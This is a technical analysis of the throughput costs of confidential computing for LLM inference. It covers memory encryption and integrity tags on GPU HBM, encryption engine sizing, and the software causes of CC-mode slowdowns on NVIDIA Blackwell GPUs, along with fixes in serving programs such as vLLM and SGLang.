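With a batch of about 281 requests, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the unprotected weights. With larger batches, the memory is idle for part of each step, and some of the tag traffic fits into that time. At 300 requests, the arithmetic takes 9.33 ms, so tags on 64-byte blocks lengthen the step by 5.5% instead of 12.5%. At 316 requests, the tags add no time, and at 357, the version numbers and the tree add none either.

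Real software doesn't reach the peak arithmetic rate, which lowers the threshold. Wei and colleagues measured just over 70% of peak on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, during long prefills. At 70% of peak, the threshold in the example falls from 281 requests to 197.

A mixture-of-experts model raises the threshold because each token uses only some of the weights, but a large batch still makes the GPU read nearly all of them. If each token uses one-sixteenth of the weights, the threshold is 16 times as high, or about 4,500 requests. Speculative decoding lowers the threshold because the model checks several tokens per request at once. If it checks four, about 70 requests require as much arithmetic as 281 would without speculative decoding.

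### Why long contexts keep decode bandwidth-bound

These thresholds leave out the KV cache. Llama 3 70B's cache takes 160 KiB per token, so a request with 8,192 tokens of context adds 0.168 ms of reading to each step, but only 0.031 ms of arithmetic on the weights and about 0.005 ms in attention. Each such request adds almost five times as much reading as arithmetic, so the tag traffic adds time at every batch size.

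The break-even point is the context length at which one request adds equal amounts of both. Leaving out the small amount of arithmetic in attention, it is

0.0311 ms / (163,840 bytes / 8 TB per second) ≈ 1,500 tokens.

If requests average more than about 1,500 tokens of context, decode is bandwidth-bound at every batch size, so tags on 64-byte blocks always reduce throughput by 11%. With shorter contexts, reading the KV cache still raises the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as memory reads. At 1,000 tokens per request, that batch size is about 820 for unprotected reads.

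Some models break even at a shorter length. Wei and colleagues put the cache of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, at about 2 GB for 8,000 tokens when each number takes two bytes. Its break-even length is about 900 tokens if the GPU does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit rate.

Tags add almost no overhead in prefill. Wei and colleagues found that an A100 left about 97% of its HBM bandwidth idle while processing prompts of 4,096 tokens, for four models of 4 to 32 billion weights. Even the full set of tags, version numbers and tree would have taken up less than 1% of the bandwidth. They propose running prefill on cheaper accelerators with GDDR memory and decode on GPUs with HBM. In such a system, full protection would add the least overhead on the GDDR accelerators, whose memory wires are also the easiest to tap.

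### Tags also take up memory

Metadata leaves less room for the KV cache, which limits the batch. A B300 has 288 GB of memory. If the weights take 70 GB and the operator fills the rest with the caches of 8,192-token requests, the estimates are:

| Protection | Memory left for data | Requests that fit | Tokens per second | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 288 GB | 162 | 4,509 | 0% |
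| 8-byte tag per 1 KB | 286 GB | 160 | 4,460 | 1.1% |
| 8-byte tag per 64 bytes | 256 GB | 138 | 3,845 | 14.7% |
| Tags, version numbers and tree per 64 bytes | 227 GB | 117 | 3,252 | 27.9% |

The step takes about 36 ms in all four cases because the GPU reads its entire memory each time, but the number of requests sharing the step changes. An operator who keeps batches small to give users faster answers won't run out of memory and loses only the 11% or 21% from the traffic.

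HBM is also expensive. Wei and colleagues estimate that it costs about $15 per gigabyte and accounts for 45% of the manufacturing cost of a B200. At that price, the 32 GB of tags for 64-byte blocks take up about $480 worth of memory per GPU, the full scheme about $910, and tags for 1 KB blocks about $33. Ma and Patterson find that HBM is getting more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary DDR memory is getting cheaper, so buying more HBM to make up for the metadata is getting more expensive.

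### Small reads and writes in large tagged blocks

Tags on 1 KB blocks add much less overhead than tags on smaller blocks, but they are a problem for data that the chip reads or writes in smaller pieces, because it needs the whole block to check or update a tag.

Llama 3 70B's KV cache takes 160 KiB per token, with 1 KiB of keys and 1 KiB of values in each of the model's 80 layers. Each of the eight key-value heads in a layer holds 128 bytes of each. If the software stores all the heads of one token together, the keys for one layer fill exactly one tagged block, and the chip can write the data and the tag without reading anything back.

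If the software stores each head separately, a 1 KB block holds the keys of eight consecutive tokens. To add a token to a partly filled block, the chip has to:

1. read the block and its tag;
2. check that the old tag is correct;
3. insert the new 128 bytes and compute a new tag;
4. write back the new data and the new tag.

Each token touches 1,280 such blocks (8 heads × 80 layers × 2, for keys and values), so the chip reads up to 1.3 MB to write 160 KiB. That is eight times the size of the entry, but for 162 requests it adds only 0.2 GB per step, less than 0.1% of what the GPU already reads. Tags that combine by XOR, like those in Seculator, could avoid the extra data reads, because the chip could compute the new tag from the old tag and the new piece.

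Small reads are more of a problem. Ordinary attention reads the whole cache, so it uses every byte of each block, but some methods save time by reading only the tokens that seem relevant. To read one 128-byte entry, the chip would have to fetch the whole 1 KB block and the 32-byte piece of memory that holds its tag, more than eight times the data it needed. With 64-byte blocks, it would fetch 160 bytes. On a chip with large tagged blocks, a method that reads scattered tokens could lose most of the time it saves.

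*SILK* (2026) describes a way to authenticate model weights as they stream from memory, with the check bits inside the data instead of in separate tags. One simulated test added small reads of a paged KV cache's block table, which records which page belongs to which request. The chip needs the table before it can request the pages, so it can't hide the wait for the check. These lookups added 6.07 percentage points to the time overhead when one tag covered 8 KiB, and 0.41 points when the table was a separate 512-byte object under SILK.

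That test used an authentication engine that handles 4 bytes per cycle, so the absolute figures may not apply to a GPU with faster engines. But the ratio between the two schemes stayed between 12 and 15 when the engine handled up to 16 bytes per cycle. Small tables would benefit from having their own tags, even if the weights and the cache use large blocks.

SILK has a similar weakness with scattered data. Reading a random 512-byte piece of the weights transferred 8.7 times as many bytes as the piece contains and took 5.3 times as long as with MAC-256, a more conventional scheme used for comparison. The chip rarely needs such a piece in a dense model, because it reads the weights in long runs.

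### Tags in the error-correction bits

A chip can avoid the tag traffic that small blocks cause by storing the tags in the memory's error-correction bits, as Intel's servers do. Conventional server memory has 8 bytes of error-correction space for every 64 bytes of data, exactly enough for an 8-byte tag.

The designer gives up some reliability in return. An error-correcting code lets the memory controller locate a flipped bit and correct it, whereas a tag only lets it detect that the block contains an error. To fix a single flipped bit, the controller could try up to 512 corrections until one matches the tag, but two flipped bits have more than 130,000 possible combinations. Such searches are tolerable if errors are rare, but they don't help when a whole memory chip fails.

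The search also weakens the tag, because each attempted correction gives a forged block another chance to match. A random change passes a 64-bit tag with a probability of 1 in 2^64, or about 1 in 2^55 if the controller tries 512 corrections, which is still safe. With a 28-bit tag, the shorter of the two lengths Intel stores, the same search would raise the probability from 1 in 268 million to about 1 in 500,000. The controller would therefore have to limit how many corrections it tries, or treat repeated failures as an attack.

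Synergy, an earlier design listed in the SILK paper, combines tags with parity, which is the XOR of the data in several memory chips. The tag detects an error, and the parity lets the controller rebuild a failed chip's contents. The parity must be stored separately and updated with each write. The scheme would suit decode, which writes very little, but an HBM read normally comes from a single die in the stack, so a designer couldn't copy the scheme directly from server memory.

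HBM may not have 8 spare bytes per 64 bytes after error correction. Larger blocks would help here too, because one 8-byte tag per 1 KB needs only 4 spare bits per 64 bytes. But the chip would have to read the whole kilobyte to collect the tag, which has the same disadvantage for small reads as before. Storing these tags separately would add only 0.8% more traffic, so a designer would gain little by giving up error correction to avoid it.

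### How many encryption engines a GPU needs

At 8 TB per second, the GPU needs 500 billion AES operations per second. Xuan and colleagues compare three AES engine designs. A pipelined engine works on many blocks at once and finishes one every clock cycle. What they call a parallel engine works on all parts of one block together and takes 11 cycles per block. A serial engine reuses a tiny circuit and takes 336 cycles per block. The table scales their figures to 8 TB per second, assuming a 1.5 GHz clock.

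| AES engine | Speed of each | Engines needed | Gates in total | Power in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 24 GB/s | 334 | 26 million | 83 W |
| Parallel | 2.2 GB/s | 3,667 | 34 million | 97 W |
| Serial | 0.07 GB/s | 112,000 | 336 million | 384 W |

Xuan and colleagues prefer the parallel engine because the pipelined one is over eight times as large. That choice makes sense for a phone chip with little memory bandwidth. At 8 TB per second, however, the pipelined engine needs the fewest gates and the least power, because it does eleven times as much work as the parallel one.

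Encryption would add little chip area. At four transistors per gate, 334 pipelined engines would have about 105 million transistors, or 0.1% of a chip with 100 billion. Wiring and buffers would add more, but even several times as much area would be a small part of a large GPU.

Power is more of a concern, because 83 W would be 8% of a 1,000 W GPU's budget. Xuan and colleagues based their simulations on 28 nm technology, which is several generations old, so a current chip should use much less energy per block. The engines also draw most of their power when memory is busy, as it is during decode, when the arithmetic units are mostly idle. During a long prefill that uses 3% of the bandwidth, the engines would need about 2.5 W if they used no power while idle.

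*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar order of magnitude by another route. It assumes 75 operations per byte for encryption and authentication, and compares the total with an H100's peak arithmetic rate:

3 × 10^12 bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11%.

The same calculation gives 13% with the example GPU's bandwidth and peak rate. It crudely assumes that each step of AES uses as much energy as an ordinary arithmetic operation. The paper recommends dedicated encryption hardware, so the 11% doesn't mean that a GPU would lose a tenth of its arithmetic speed.

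### Engines for authentication

The chip also needs circuits to compute the tags. In GCM, a common way to combine AES with authentication, each tag takes one extra AES operation and each 16 bytes of data take one finite-field multiplication. The extra AES operations raise the number of pipelined engines from 334 to 417 with a tag for every 64 bytes, but only to 339 with a tag for every 1 KB. The multipliers are additional, and their number depends on the bandwidth rather than on how much data each tag covers.

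Other algorithms need more engines. Seculator computes its tags with SHA-256, a standard hash function that takes 64 rounds for each 64 bytes of input. Each input contains 64 bytes of data plus the layer, the version number and other details, so hashing it takes at least two passes, or 128 rounds. At one round per cycle and 1.5 GHz, an engine would handle 0.75 GB of data per second, and the example GPU would need more than 10,000 engines.

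SILK uses Ascon, a cipher designed for small devices. An Ascon engine that handles 4 bytes per cycle would process 6 GB per second at 1.5 GHz, so the GPU would need about 1,300 engines. The SILK paper also gives results for an engine four times as fast, but notes that the engine's designers haven't yet confirmed it can reach its intended clock speed.

### What the published area and power figures cover

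GuardNN gives the most optimistic figures in the literature. Hua and colleagues calculated that 344 AES engines would protect Google's first TPU and add 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power. That is close to the 334 pipelined engines in the example, but GuardNN's engines are much slower. Each one takes up 0.0031 square millimetres in 28 nm technology, uses 3.85 milliwatts, and encrypts 991 megabits (0.12 GB) per second at 875 MHz. At the TPU's clock speed of 700 MHz, 344 of them just match its memory bandwidth of 272 gigabits (34 GB) per second.

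The example GPU has 235 times that bandwidth, so it would need about 64,600 of these engines even at 875 MHz. In the same technology, they would occupy 200 square millimetres and draw 249 W, more than three times the power of the whole TPU. The 1.8% figure is therefore right for a chip with slow memory but a poor guide to the overhead with HBM. Newer technology would reduce both the area and the power. Hua and colleagues suggest using fewer, faster engines instead, though they expect the total overhead to be about the same.

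Shrivastava and Sarangi report that the AES-128 unit in Seculator, designed at 28 nm and scaled to 8 nm, occupies 3,900 square micrometres and uses 640 microwatts. If the unit finishes one block per cycle, 334 of them would need only 1.3 square millimetres. The unit's area would suit a fast engine. An ideal shrink from 28 to 8 nm divides area by about 12, so the 28 nm design would be 15 times the size of GuardNN's engine.

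The 640-microwatt power figure can't be scaled to a GPU. If the unit processed one block per cycle at the accelerator's clock speed of 2.75 GHz, it would use 0.23 picojoules per block, about 700 times less than Xuan and colleagues give for a pipelined engine. Newer technology can't explain a gap that large, so either the unit is much slower or the figure describes a circuit that is idle most of the time.

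FPGA figures show the same problem. Hua and colleagues' MgX paper cites an encryption and authentication core that would use 16.3% as many lookup tables (an FPGA's basic logic units) as the CHaiDNN accelerator. But the core handles only 8 gigabits (1 GB) per second, about a twentieth of the peak memory bandwidth in their simulation. Matching that peak would take about 21 cores, which would use more than three times as many lookup tables as the accelerator.

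The GuardNN prototype used a more efficient engine without authentication. Each pipelined engine can encrypt 3.2 GB per second at 200 MHz and added 8.2% to the accelerator's lookup tables. The prototype needed three engines to keep up with CHaiDNN's memory traffic, so encryption added about a quarter to the accelerator's logic. FPGAs are inefficient at encryption, and a custom chip would need far less area, but the example shows that the overhead can look small when the engine is too slow to keep up with memory traffic.

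Extra traffic also uses energy. In the DDR4 simulation by Xuan and colleagues, MgX with 64-byte blocks increased the energy for memory accesses by 13.8%, close to the 12.5% increase in traffic. With 512-byte blocks, energy still rose by 8.9%, probably because large blocks often don't line up with the tiles.

### One engine for several pads

SeDA, a design by Xuan and colleagues, is meant to avoid adding AES engines. One engine produces a single pad for a whole data block. The chip then XORs that pad with the round keys, which AES derives from its main key, so that each 16-byte piece of the block gets a different pad. XOR gates are tiny, and in their simulation the area and power hardly grew as bandwidth increased.

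The saving creates a serious security problem. Two pads in the same block differ only by the XOR of two round keys. An attacker who knows the contents of two pieces, for example because both are all zeros, can compute that difference from the ciphertext. AES-128 forms most of each round key by XORing parts of the previous round key with parts of the new one. If the two pieces used consecutive round keys, the attacker can therefore use the difference to recover a complete round key, and then the main key that protects the whole memory.

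The later version of the design picks random combinations of round keys, which makes this calculation harder. Xuan and colleagues argue that the address and version number in each pad prevent any useful pattern. But those values affect only the part of the pad shared by all the pieces in a block, and that part cancels out when an attacker compares two pieces. Until cryptographers have examined the scheme, an estimate for a GPU should assume a full set of engines.

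### Commercial encryption cores and added delay

Chipmakers can buy designs for fast encryption engines. Synopsys' *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption* advertises a core that handles up to 4,096 bits per cycle and can connect to HBM controllers. At 1 GHz, according to Synopsys, the core processes about 4 terabits per second, or half a terabyte per second. Sixteen such cores could handle 8 TB per second. Ma and Patterson list eight memory stacks for a GPU with HBM3E, so each stack would need two cores.

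These are a vendor's claims, and they cover only encryption. Rambus' *Inline Memory Encryption IP* lists "integrity" as well as XTS encryption for one of its engines. XTS produces no tags, so "integrity" may refer to faults inside the engine rather than tampering with memory. That engine's 128-bit interface carries 16 bytes per cycle, the same as a pipelined AES engine.

Encryption also delays each read. Semiconductor Engineering's *Implementing Memory Encryption To Protect Data In Use* gives a simple rule of one clock cycle per round of AES, or 14 cycles with a 256-bit key. At 1.5 GHz, this is 9.3 nanoseconds, so the example GPU would need about 75 KB more data in flight to maintain its bandwidth, or 9 KB for each stack.

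Synopsys claims faster designs, with a delay of 2 cycles for an engine built into its DDR memory controllers and as little as 4 cycles for its large core. At 1 GHz, a 4-cycle delay would require only 32 KB more data in flight across the whole GPU. CloakLM's "prohibitive overhead on every memory access" is hard to reconcile with delays this short, unless the GPU has too few encryption engines for its bandwidth.

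## How much of the single-GPU loss is software

On a single B200, CC mode can reduce throughput by less than 1% or by nearly 40%, according to Confidential.ai's paper *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The GPU computes at almost full speed in both cases. CC mode slows the commands and small messages that pass between the CPU and GPU at every decode step. The serving software determines how many are sent and whether the GPU has to wait for them.

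### One decode step in CC mode

A program on the CPU, called the scheduler, decides which requests go into the next decode step and tells the GPU what to do. Each step involves three kinds of traffic:

1. The CPU sends small inputs, such as index tables for the requests in the batch.
2. The CPU sends kernel launches, each of which tells the GPU to run one function.
3. The GPU chooses the next token for each request, and the CPU reads these tokens back to see which answers are complete.

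Without confidential computing (CC) mode, the GPU reads inputs and commands directly from the CPU's memory. In CC mode, it can't read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the CPU encrypts each input and places it in the bounce buffer, a shared staging area in host memory. The GPU then copies the input from the buffer and decrypts it. Output tokens return the same way, and kernel launches go through an encrypted command channel to a microcontroller on the GPU.

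Encryption itself takes very little time because so little data moves between the CPU and GPU per token. In one of Confidential.ai's decode tests, it used 0.5% of CPU time. Most of the delay comes from setting up each transfer and from the CPU or GPU waiting for a transfer to finish.

### The cost of a kernel launch

Two companies timed kernel launches on Blackwell GPUs, Confidential.ai on a B200 and Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, on a B300.

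| Operation | GPU | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One launch | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Waiting for the GPU, without a launch | B200 | 1.62 µs | 1.67 µs |
| One launch in a series | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs |
| One launch, then waiting for its result | B300 | 14 µs | 55 µs |

Verma and Drean found that a launch in a series took about 2.0 times as long in CC mode on Hopper and 3.5 times as long on the B300. With the wait included, the ratios were about 2.6 and 3.9. This is one reason Blackwell loses more than Hopper. An academic study, *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (2025), found that launches took up to 5.31 times as long.

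Launch overhead also depends on how the operator configures the machine. When the B200 was part of an eight-GPU confidential group, each launch took about 31 µs. Verma and Drean saw a similar increase from one to two Blackwell GPUs, but none on Hopper. They can't explain the increase, though they found that most launch overhead comes from setup before encryption.

A CUDA graph avoids most of these launches because the software records a fixed sequence of GPU commands once and then replays it with a single command. Confidential.ai tested this with a small program that imitates a decode step for eight requests. The program has 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and a final output layer, or 181 launches in total.

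| How the program runs the step | CC mode off | CC mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The test shows that the extra time comes from the launches, since the GPU does the same calculations in both rows. From it, Confidential.ai derives a simple model:

extra time per step = number of launches × 12 µs

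But the model underestimates the extra time in the test. It predicts 2,172 µs for 181 launches, while the measured figure is 3,714 µs, or 20.5 µs per launch. Even if the GPU had been idle during every launch, 181 launches at 15.7 µs plus 2,500 µs of computing would take 5.3 ms, less than the 6.4 ms measured. Launches therefore seem to take longer in a realistic step than when timed in isolation. Confidential.ai describes 12 µs as a minimum because launches take longer in eight-GPU groups.

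### Do launches explain the loss in vLLM?

Real serving programs rarely put a whole step into one graph because some operations can't go into a graph. They record the parts before and after those operations as separate graphs. vLLM splits the step at every attention layer, so it still sends many commands per step.

Confidential.ai ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM on one B200 with a batch of eight. CC mode cut throughput by 33%, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. At eight tokens per step, step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 ms, an increase of 2.28 ms. At about 12 µs per launch, that increase corresponds to roughly 185 launches per step. Confidential.ai reports that vLLM sends that many, and concludes that the synthetic test predicted the real loss "to the submission".

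That conclusion is too strong. The paper doesn't report a separate count of vLLM's launches. It gets the 185 by dividing the measured delay by an assumed time per launch, and any delay would give some number of launches this way. At the 20.5 µs per launch implied by the synthetic step, the same delay would correspond to 111 launches. To confirm the model, someone would have to count the launches first and then predict the delay from that count.

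In a later section, the paper also attributes the same loss, a roughly 50% slowdown in vLLM, to the blocking token readback. Both causes may contribute, but if the readback accounts for part of the delay, the launches can't account for all of it.

Yin and Wang, of Phala, reject the launch explanation for vLLM on a B300. They ran Qwen3.6-27B with 128 simultaneous requests and timed each operation. Almost all the extra time came from one kind of operation, which allocates a new buffer and copies a small input to the GPU. Each call took 31.7 µs without CC mode and 1,389 µs with it. vLLM makes six such calls per step, which adds 8.1 ms, close to the measured increase of 8.7 ms per token.

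Their case against launches as a cause of the loss is weaker. They cite a CUDA graph of 96,000 matrix multiplications that ran at full speed in CC mode, but a single graph needs only one launch, so this test doesn't measure the overhead of many launches. They also report that running the model without graphs slowed the protected and unprotected systems equally. The other two groups found that it slowed the protected system more. In Confidential.ai's vLLM test, the loss rose from 33% to 48% without graphs, and Verma and Drean saw the overhead rise by 25 to 35 percentage points.

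Small copies are also much faster in other tests. Yin and Wang inferred a fixed setup time of about 330 µs from CPU timings, but Confidential.ai measured 3 to 6 µs of encryption setup for small transfers, and Yin and Wang's own 32-byte test copies took only 40 µs each. So the 1,389 µs is probably mostly time spent waiting for other transfers. This would also explain why their attempts to speed up the copies themselves saved at most 1 ms per step, while a scheduling change saved about 4 ms.

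### How the token readback stalls the scheduler

Serving programs normally hide the time the CPU takes by overlapping its work with the GPU's. In Mini-SGLang's *overlap scheduling*, the CPU processes the results of the previous batch and prepares the next one while the GPU runs the current batch.

This works only if the scheduler can request the new tokens without waiting for them. Without CC mode, the copy command returns as soon as CUDA has queued the copy. In CC mode, it returns only after the CPU has done its share of the encryption. On an H100, a command to copy 32 MB to the GPU returned after 1.43 µs without CC mode and after 5,252 µs with it (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024, *PipeLLM*).

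The token readback is tiny, about 512 bytes for 128 requests. But the copy can't start until the GPU has produced the tokens, so the scheduler is stuck until the step ends. The GPU then has nothing to do while the CPU prepares the next step. Roughly,

- step time with overlap = the longer of GPU time and CPU time;
- step time without overlap = GPU time + CPU time.

Confidential.ai measured the effect of CC mode on Qwen3-8B with unmodified SGLang, which overlaps CPU and GPU work by default. Throughput fell by 34.4% with 16 simultaneous requests, 34.6% with 32 and 38.9% with 64. With 64 requests, the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms, and the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%.

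Yin and Wang's results suggest that losing the overlap is enough to cause a delay of this size. On a B300 without CC mode, turning off overlap in vLLM raised the time per token by 2.92 ms, from 23.64 to 26.56 ms. This is close to the 2.80 ms that CC mode added in the SGLang test, though the match may be partly luck because the programs and models differ.

Judging by the throughput figures, CC mode added about 2.2 ms per step with 16 requests and 3.7 ms with 64, probably because the CPU has more work to do between steps when it handles more requests. A larger batch therefore doesn't reduce this loss as it would if the delay were fixed.

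### Three models, three losses

Confidential.ai's low figures come from two other models.

| Model on one B200 | Software | Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unmodified SGLang, overlap on | 16 to 64 | 34.4–38.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Unmodified SGLang, overlap off | 16 to 64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang with fixes for CC mode | 1 to 32 | −0.2 to 0.6% |

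Nemotron can't use overlap in this software because the model has an internal state that each step has to update for the next. The server without CC mode had no overlap either, so the comparison doesn't measure the slowdown from losing it. The roughly 2% loss is correct for Nemotron, but an operator who turns off overlap for another model will lose more.

CC mode added 0.33 to 0.36 ms per token for Nemotron at all three loads. The paper attributes the remaining overhead to encryption setup, but that takes only about 11 µs, a thirtieth of the added time. Unrecorded launches or small inputs may account for the rest.

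Nemotron's steps are also longer, so the same delay is a smaller fraction of each step. At 64 requests, they took 21.8 ms without CC mode, compared with 5.5 ms for Qwen3-8B. If CC mode had added 2.8 ms to Nemotron's step, the loss would have been 11%. So the difference between 39% and 2% comes partly from the model and partly from the overlap setting.

The fix moves the token readback to a second CPU thread. The copy still blocks that thread, but the scheduler can prepare the next step in the meantime. Confidential.ai combined this with two smaller changes. The first stops the software from requesting a special kind of host memory that has no benefit in CC mode. The second changes how the software times different versions of each GPU function to choose the fastest. CC mode restricts the usual timer to prevent information leaks, and that timer can return negative values. The software now reads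 a different clock on the GPU, so it can choose the fastest version again.

With these changes, Qwen2.5-72B had no measurable loss in the main test. Over ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The paper has no result for this model without the changes, so these figures don't show how much of the loss the changes removed. But longer steps alone can't explain a loss near zero, since a 3 ms delay would reduce throughput by 13% even if each step took 20 ms.

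The same paper has better evidence for the fix in a short before-and-after result. On a single GPU, the worker reduced the time per token in CC mode from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without CC mode. The paper doesn't name the model, but the times are close to those for Qwen3-8B.

### Smaller changes to vLLM

Yin and Wang tried two changes to vLLM. The simpler one is a command-line option that turns off overlap. Overlap reduced performance on the B300 in CC mode because vLLM spent time coordinating transfers that could no longer run in parallel. The other change is a patch of about 30 lines that moves the readback to a worker thread. The table gives the losses for Qwen3.6-27B relative to unprotected vLLM with overlap on.

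| Test | Default settings | Overlap off | Worker thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 requests, first test | 21.5% | 9.2% | Not tested |
| 128 requests, second test | 22.0% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| 512 requests | 16.5% | 16.9% | 8.3% |

Turning off overlap recovered 57% of the loss in the first test, which is the figure Yin and Wang give, but only 22% in the second and nothing with 512 requests. They also describe the remaining loss from CC mode as about 1%. That figure compares two servers with overlap off, so it leaves out the 8% that the unprotected server lost without overlap.

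The paper's summary also overstates the benefit of the worker thread. By the paper's own figures, the thread recovered about half the loss, raising throughput to 92% of the unprotected level. The summary states that it recovered up to 92% of the loss. Yin and Wang had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test.

On an H200, overlap neither helped nor hurt vLLM in CC mode, and the worker thread increased throughput by 6% to 7%, so the effect has the same direction on both generations. But the modified vLLM still lost 8% to 15% on the B300, while SGLang with fixes lost almost nothing on the B200. Neither group tested both programs with the same model, so the remaining loss could come from vLLM or the workload.

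### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can make these delays worse, because the number of guessed tokens that the model accepts varies from step to step. If the CPU needs that number to prepare the next step, each step involves extra messages between CPU and GPU.

Verma and Drean measured single-GPU overheads of 21% to 26% without speculative decoding and about 70% with it. If these figures refer to time per token, as most of their decode results do, and speculative decoding doubles the speed of an unprotected server, it would speed up a server in CC mode by a factor of roughly 1.5 (2 × 1.24 / 1.70, taking 24% as the overhead without it). With the same overheads, speculative decoding would slow down the confidential server if it sped up the unprotected one by a factor of less than 1.37.

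Yin and Wang also found some of their highest losses with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model that uses speculative decoding. It was slower by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42 in CC mode, a throughput loss of 23% to 59%, and the loss was largest with a single request. They didn't report results for the same model without speculative decoding, so it's unclear how much of the loss the technique causes.

Better software can remove many of the extra messages. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, describes a design that runs each round as three CUDA graphs with no data passing through the CPU between them. The number of accepted tokens stays on the GPU. The CPU still uses the tokens to detect the end of an answer, but it does so one step late, so this check doesn't delay the next round.

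LMSYS developed this design for ordinary GPUs, where it copies the tokens in the background. In CC mode that copy would block the thread that requests it, so the design would still need a worker. With both changes, speculative decoding should lose much less than 70%, but none of these groups has published a test of the two together.

### Loading weights and moving caches

For large transfers, encryption speed does matter. The table shows how fast each group could copy data from the CPU to the GPU.

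| Who measured | GPU | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | H100 | 55.3 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
| Verma and Drean, ordinary memory | B300 | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |
| Confidential.ai | B200 | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5–10 GB/s |

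Pinned memory is host memory that the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly. It is normally faster than ordinary memory, but in CC mode it was slower. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA hasn't optimized the use of pinned memory in CC mode.

One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. A single core on Confidential.ai's server could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, and using more threads didn't help. Yin and Wang copied from several processes at once, each with its own connection to the GPU, and this raised the rate to 34.2 GB per second on the B300.

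These rates matter little for a model that stays in GPU memory. A terabyte of weights spread over eight GPUs is 125 GB per GPU. Copying that takes about 11 seconds at 11.3 GB per second, compared with 2.3 seconds without CC mode, assuming the disks keep up and all eight GPUs load at the same time.

Poor loading software can cause a much longer delay. In Yin and Wang's loading test, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load 59 GiB of weights, which the link could have carried in under 6 seconds even in CC mode. Using eight loading threads cut this to 57 seconds, and an existing faster loader took 36 seconds. Their own loader took 20 seconds with several connections open at once, and 8.4 seconds when it opened them in advance. The slowest load took 34 times as long as the fastest. CC mode was on for both, so the difference comes from the loader, although Yin and Wang call it a slowdown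 from CC mode.

The CPU-GPU link becomes a lasting bottleneck when the software keeps moving data across it during inference. Tan and colleagues tested the extreme case, running a 66-billion-weight model that needs 132 GB of memory on an H100 with only 80 GB. The server had to copy some of the weights from the CPU repeatedly. CC mode cut the copying rate from about 64 to 6 GB per second, and throughput fell by up to 88.2%.

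More commonly, a server moves the KV caches of paused requests to the CPU when GPU memory is full. With a 30-billion-parameter model, which fits on the GPU, CC mode reduced performance by 33.3% to 52.8%. At low request rates, when the server didn't need to move any caches, CC mode made almost no difference.

The PipeLLM system predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in separate threads while the GPU computes. This is possible because serving programs move data in predictable patterns, such as loading layers in order or bringing back the most recently paused request first.

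Wrong predictions are a problem because the CPU and GPU both keep a counter to prevent an attacker from replaying old messages, and each transfer uses the counter's next value. If the GPU needs different data first, the data encrypted in advance may have the wrong counter value. PipeLLM then reorders the requests or sends dummy transfers until the counters match. In a test where PipeLLM never predicted the order correctly, performance fell by only 8.3%.

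PipeLLM reduced the loss from 88.2% to under 19.6% for models too large for the GPU, and from 33.3–52.8% to 5.2–14.2% for the moved caches. Most of the remaining loss comes from copying, which reached only about 40 GB per second even when encryption no longer slowed it. The dummy transfers could also let someone watching the link learn when the server is moving data. Tan and colleagues leave open whether this is a real risk.

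Yin and Wang took the simpler approach of moving less data. By default, vLLM copied every cache block to the CPU in case it was needed again. When they limited copying to blocks vLLM had already used at least twice, the copied data fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On an RTX Pro 6000 in confidential-computing mode, the time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 ms.

### How far the fixes have spread

By mid-2026, some serving programs had adopted the fixes, but the fixes were not yet standard. TensorRT-LLM had made the most progress. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists a worker thread for two speculative decoding methods among the program's changes, and Verma and Drean cite this change as one reason for TensorRT-LLM's low overhead of about 1%.

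SGLang's fixes were still in a separate branch, not in 0.5.13, the regular release that lost 34% to 39% in Confidential.ai's test. NVIDIA also used a regular release, 0.5.12, in its own benchmark, but added changes to it.

Other improvements made for all users also help in CC mode. In July 2026, SGLang added support for recording the whole prefill phase as a CUDA graph, at first for only two of its attention libraries. This reduces the number of launches, which matters more in CC mode because each launch takes several times as long.

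vLLM had no complete fix. Operators could turn off overlap, and Phala had its experimental patch. Tinfoil was working on changes that reduced the overhead for one model by 40% in some experiments. Verma and Drean also expect NVIDIA to move some of the fixes into its drivers, which would help every serving program without changes to each.

### Direct encrypted access to the GPU

A new standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), should remove the bounce buffer. It lets a confidential virtual machine verify a device such as a GPU and then give that device direct access to private memory. Hardware at both ends of the link encrypts the traffic, so the CPU no longer has to encrypt each message in software.

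Copies could then run in the background again, and the token readback would no longer need a worker thread. Pinned memory would regain its advantage, and servers could load weights and move caches much faster. The effect on kernel launches is harder to predict. Verma and Drean expect direct access to remove most of the overhead, but some could remain if much of the launch overhead comes from setup in NVIDIA's firmware.

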